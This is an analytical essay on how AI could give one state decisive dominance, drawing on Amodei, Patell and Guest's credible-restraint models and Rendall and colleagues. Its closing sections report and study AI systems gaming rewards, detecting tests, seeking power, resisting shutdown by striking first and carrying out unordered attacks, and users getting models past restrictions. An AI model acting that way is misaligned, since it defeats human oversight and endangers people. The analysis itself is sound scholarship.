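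Suppose AI makes the leader five times as strong and leaves the others as they were. Its strength would rise to 200, more than three times that of all the others combined, so it could offend its allies at little risk. Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to gathering intelligence. Today, a leading state needs its citizens and partners for much of this work.

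Soldiers can also restrain governments by refusing orders. Amodei warns that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to refuse. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, possibly by giving judges an off switch, and he would ban their domestic use. According to The Decoder, his main concern is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

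The leader would also lose fewer lives in war. A government that could send machines instead of soldiers would face less opposition at home. If machines also produced most of the income it taxed, it would depend less on the goodwill of workers.

The leading state would still depend partly on its partners. American companies still need foreign partners to make advanced chips, so these partners have more influence over an American lead than the size of their armies suggests. A coalition would restrain its leader better if no member could build the most powerful AI alone than if the other members merely received the leader's help. But the leader might use AI to build the factories it lacks at home, and its partners would then lose most of their influence.

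The dominant state could still choose to treat its allies well, and a democracy with working courts probably would for some time. Organski's theory is less reassuring here than it seems, because the leader he described satisfied other states partly because it needed them.

### Would the leader still gain from a thriving world economy?

In the earlier example of an emergency lending fund, the largest state paid the full cost of 30 because it gained 40. If AI and robots let that state make most of what it used to buy abroad, a foreign crisis would hurt it less, so it would gain less from the fund. If its gain fell to 10, it would have no selfish reason to pay, however much the fund was worth to everyone else.

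The dominant state's wealth might instead make it more generous, for the sake of prestige or conscience. A bill of 30 is a heavy burden for a government with an income of 300 but a trivial one for a government with 30,000. Amodei's 2024 case for helping poor countries rests largely on conscience. He wrote that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest, and his "dream scenario" had developing economies growing by 20% a year. Such generosity could do enormous good, but a later government could end it without hurting its own economy.

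The leader would have a stronger interest in preventing the misuse of AI. Engineered viruses and cyberattacks can cross borders, so the leader could not fully protect itself while ignoring everyone else. A state dominant through AI may therefore be more dependable as a source of security than as a market or a lender.

That security could be intrusive. To stop a group abroad from designing a biological weapon, the leader might insist on monitoring another country's data centres or limiting its chips. People in that country would be safer from terrorists but more exposed to the leader's power. Kindleberger's emergency loans posed less of this problem because a government could decline to borrow.

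### Can a dominant state make a believable promise?

Waltz's reasoning about unchecked power implies that Chinese officials would have to plan for what an American-led coalition could do to them, whatever its members said they wanted. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for asking whether a state is autocratic rather than whether it is aggressive abroad. The second question is better, but a cautious rival could not rely on the answer for long, because an election could replace a peaceful government with an aggressive one.

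Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could credibly promise its rivals that it would never "trample" another country, which they define as using a decisive advantage to threaten that country's survival. The promise would not require the United States to give up its lead.

They divide the available methods into two groups. In a costly signal, a government gives up or risks something to show its intentions or change its own incentives. A foreclosure guarantee makes trampling difficult or impossible. They describe four kinds of costly signal.

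| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Would it hold back a government bent on dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | Only if breaking the vow costs more than dominance is worth |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending heavily on research into AI that follows its rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research every year | No |
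| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Leaving AI chips in another country's hands | Only if the stake is large enough |

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why sunk costs fail as signals of restraint. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing extra to a restrained one, and that either would lose 40 if a rival launched a preventive war. A restrained government would give up as much as 40 to send a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 140, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance later. The aggressive government would therefore match any sacrifice the restrained one was willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from it.

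Tying hands can work in the same game only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be that severe. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may have few ways to punish a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

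#### When power or intentions change

Two further problems make any such promise harder to believe. The first, the power-shift problem, is that AI could make today's penalties too small to matter. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion, roughly 3% of its current annual output, with a neutral country and would lose it by attacking a rival. If the US economy then grew by 30% a year, the deposit would equal only about 0.3% of annual output nine years later, and an aggressive government could easily accept the loss.

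Holding chips abroad would be a better version of this arrangement, because the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Until then, the United States could use them remotely. But it could still build more chips at home, or attack the host and the rival together.

The second is the type-shift problem: a government's intentions can change. A restrained president might make the promise and a more aggressive successor might inherit the advantage, or the same president might become more ambitious once dominance was within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the rival would lose 20 units from war and 100 from being trampled, it would hold back as long as the risk was no more than 20%.

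#### Making an attack impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems if it worked, because the leader's intentions would no longer matter. One example is a missile that switches itself off when it enters a particular country's airspace. The rival would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction and that the leader had no large stock of ordinary missiles.

Guarantees about AI itself are harder to give. Developers might train every American system to refuse to help with trampling, but users can often get models to do what their makers tried to prevent. The rival would also need to know that no secret data centre held an unrestricted model. Even a system that followed its restrictions might invent something for peaceful purposes that the armed forces could later use as a weapon, or help to build a successor without the same restrictions.

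Patell and Guest also suggest ordinary legal reforms, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, but the effect of these reforms would depend on their wording. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by machines could be over in an afternoon and involve no soldiers. Machines that remove soldiers as a restraint could therefore also fall outside laws written for wars fought by soldiers.

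These difficulties are most serious if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to abuse it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure. Suppose Chinese leaders see an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get it, and a 50% chance that it would then abuse it against China. The combined risk is 32%, above the 20% they can tolerate. If American reassurance lowered only the last figure, to 30%, the combined risk would fall to about 19%.

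Partial reassurance could therefore help a good deal, even if no American promise is fully believable. But the risk in this example also depends heavily on leaders' guesses. If Chinese leaders became certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States could gain it, the same reassurance would leave the risk at 30%.

### What American policy in 2026 tells other states

No state has a decisive advantage yet, so the present leader's conduct is only indirect evidence of how a dominant state would behave. Patell and Guest's argument also suggests that good behaviour should count for less than bad, because even an aggressive government has good reason to act kindly while its rivals can still stop it.

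American policy on chips has been mixed. In his June essay, Amodei credited export controls with much of the American lead in AI and wanted Congress to tighten them. Yet Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to keep a monopoly would be unlikely to sell such chips to its main rival, so the sales are better evidence of restraint than a speech. They are still not very good evidence, because the government may have wanted to help an American company.

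Allies have more reason to worry about access to finished AI. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order came a day after Amodei's essay on sharing AI within a coalition. The department may have had sound security reasons, but even a short suspension would show foreign governments and companies that Washington can cut them off from American models at very short notice. A government that relied on such a model to defend its networks would have good reason to want its own.

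President Trump's statements do little to reassure other countries. Rendall and colleagues quote his boast in September that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would stay ahead. The "others" include allies. This is ordinary political language and weak evidence of how he would use a decisive advantage, but it suggests that his government sees the lead mainly as a national possession. Amodei's coalition would require the United States to share the chips and the benefits.

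### If the lead never ended

No earlier theorist of dominance expected it to be permanent. Organski thought industrialisation would keep moving countries up and down the ranking, and Gilpin thought every leader would eventually find leadership too expensive. Amodei's "eternal 1991" would end this turnover among leading states, and so would the decisive advantage that many writers on AI describe.

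A permanent lead would remove one cause of war. The declining states Copeland studied attacked because they expected to become weaker, and a state that could not decline would not have that fear. But a permanent lead would also remove two reasons for restraint. In the past, a dissatisfied state could wait, since its position might improve in a generation, and a leader that expected to be weaker one day had some reason to set a good example for its successor.

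The type-shift problem also gets worse over time. In the example above, the rival could tolerate a 20% risk that the leader would turn aggressive. If the chance were 3% a year, the total risk would pass 20% in the eighth year and reach 78% after fifty. One bad government in half a century could be enough, because other states would have no later chance to correct the balance.

Patell and Guest therefore think a temporary advantage would be easier to accept, since the leader would have to keep its promises only until others caught up. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and copying their models. If a lead of that size were both decisive and certain to end, rivals would have a reason to wait, but the leader would have Copeland's reason to use its advantage before it ran out.

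### If the AI itself became dominant

These arguments all assume that a government decides how to use the leading state's power. Rendall and colleagues warn that this assumption may be wrong. They write that a state with superintelligence could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy, but if the AI escaped control, "it might itself become the hierarch."

They give several reasons to take this seriously. Developers train AI systems by rewarding certain behaviour, and capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Training also reveals little about why a system behaves as it does, and some systems can tell when they are being tested. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

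There is no agreement on how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The OpenAI incident was a much smaller failure, but it showed that a company's agents could carry out attacks it had not ordered. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

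Some people treat this danger as a reason to seek dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it to work on safety. A developer with a year to spare can do more testing than one with a week. Rendall and colleagues reply that racing for the lead leaves less time for safety research, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. A lead improves safety only if the government is willing to slow down once it is ahead.

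The older theories would be of limited use if people lost control of the AI. A superintelligence might not need satisfied allies or a thriving world economy, and nobody could vote it out for breaking a promise. The logic of preventive war might still apply, however. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to shut it down. Each then has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

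Efforts to reassure rival states could make this danger worse. To guarantee that American AI would never help to trample China, developers might have to build systems whose commitments nobody could later change, and make each system pass those commitments on to its successors. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is risky, because developers may need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents. If the developers had made a mistake in those goals, the guarantee would stop them from correcting it.
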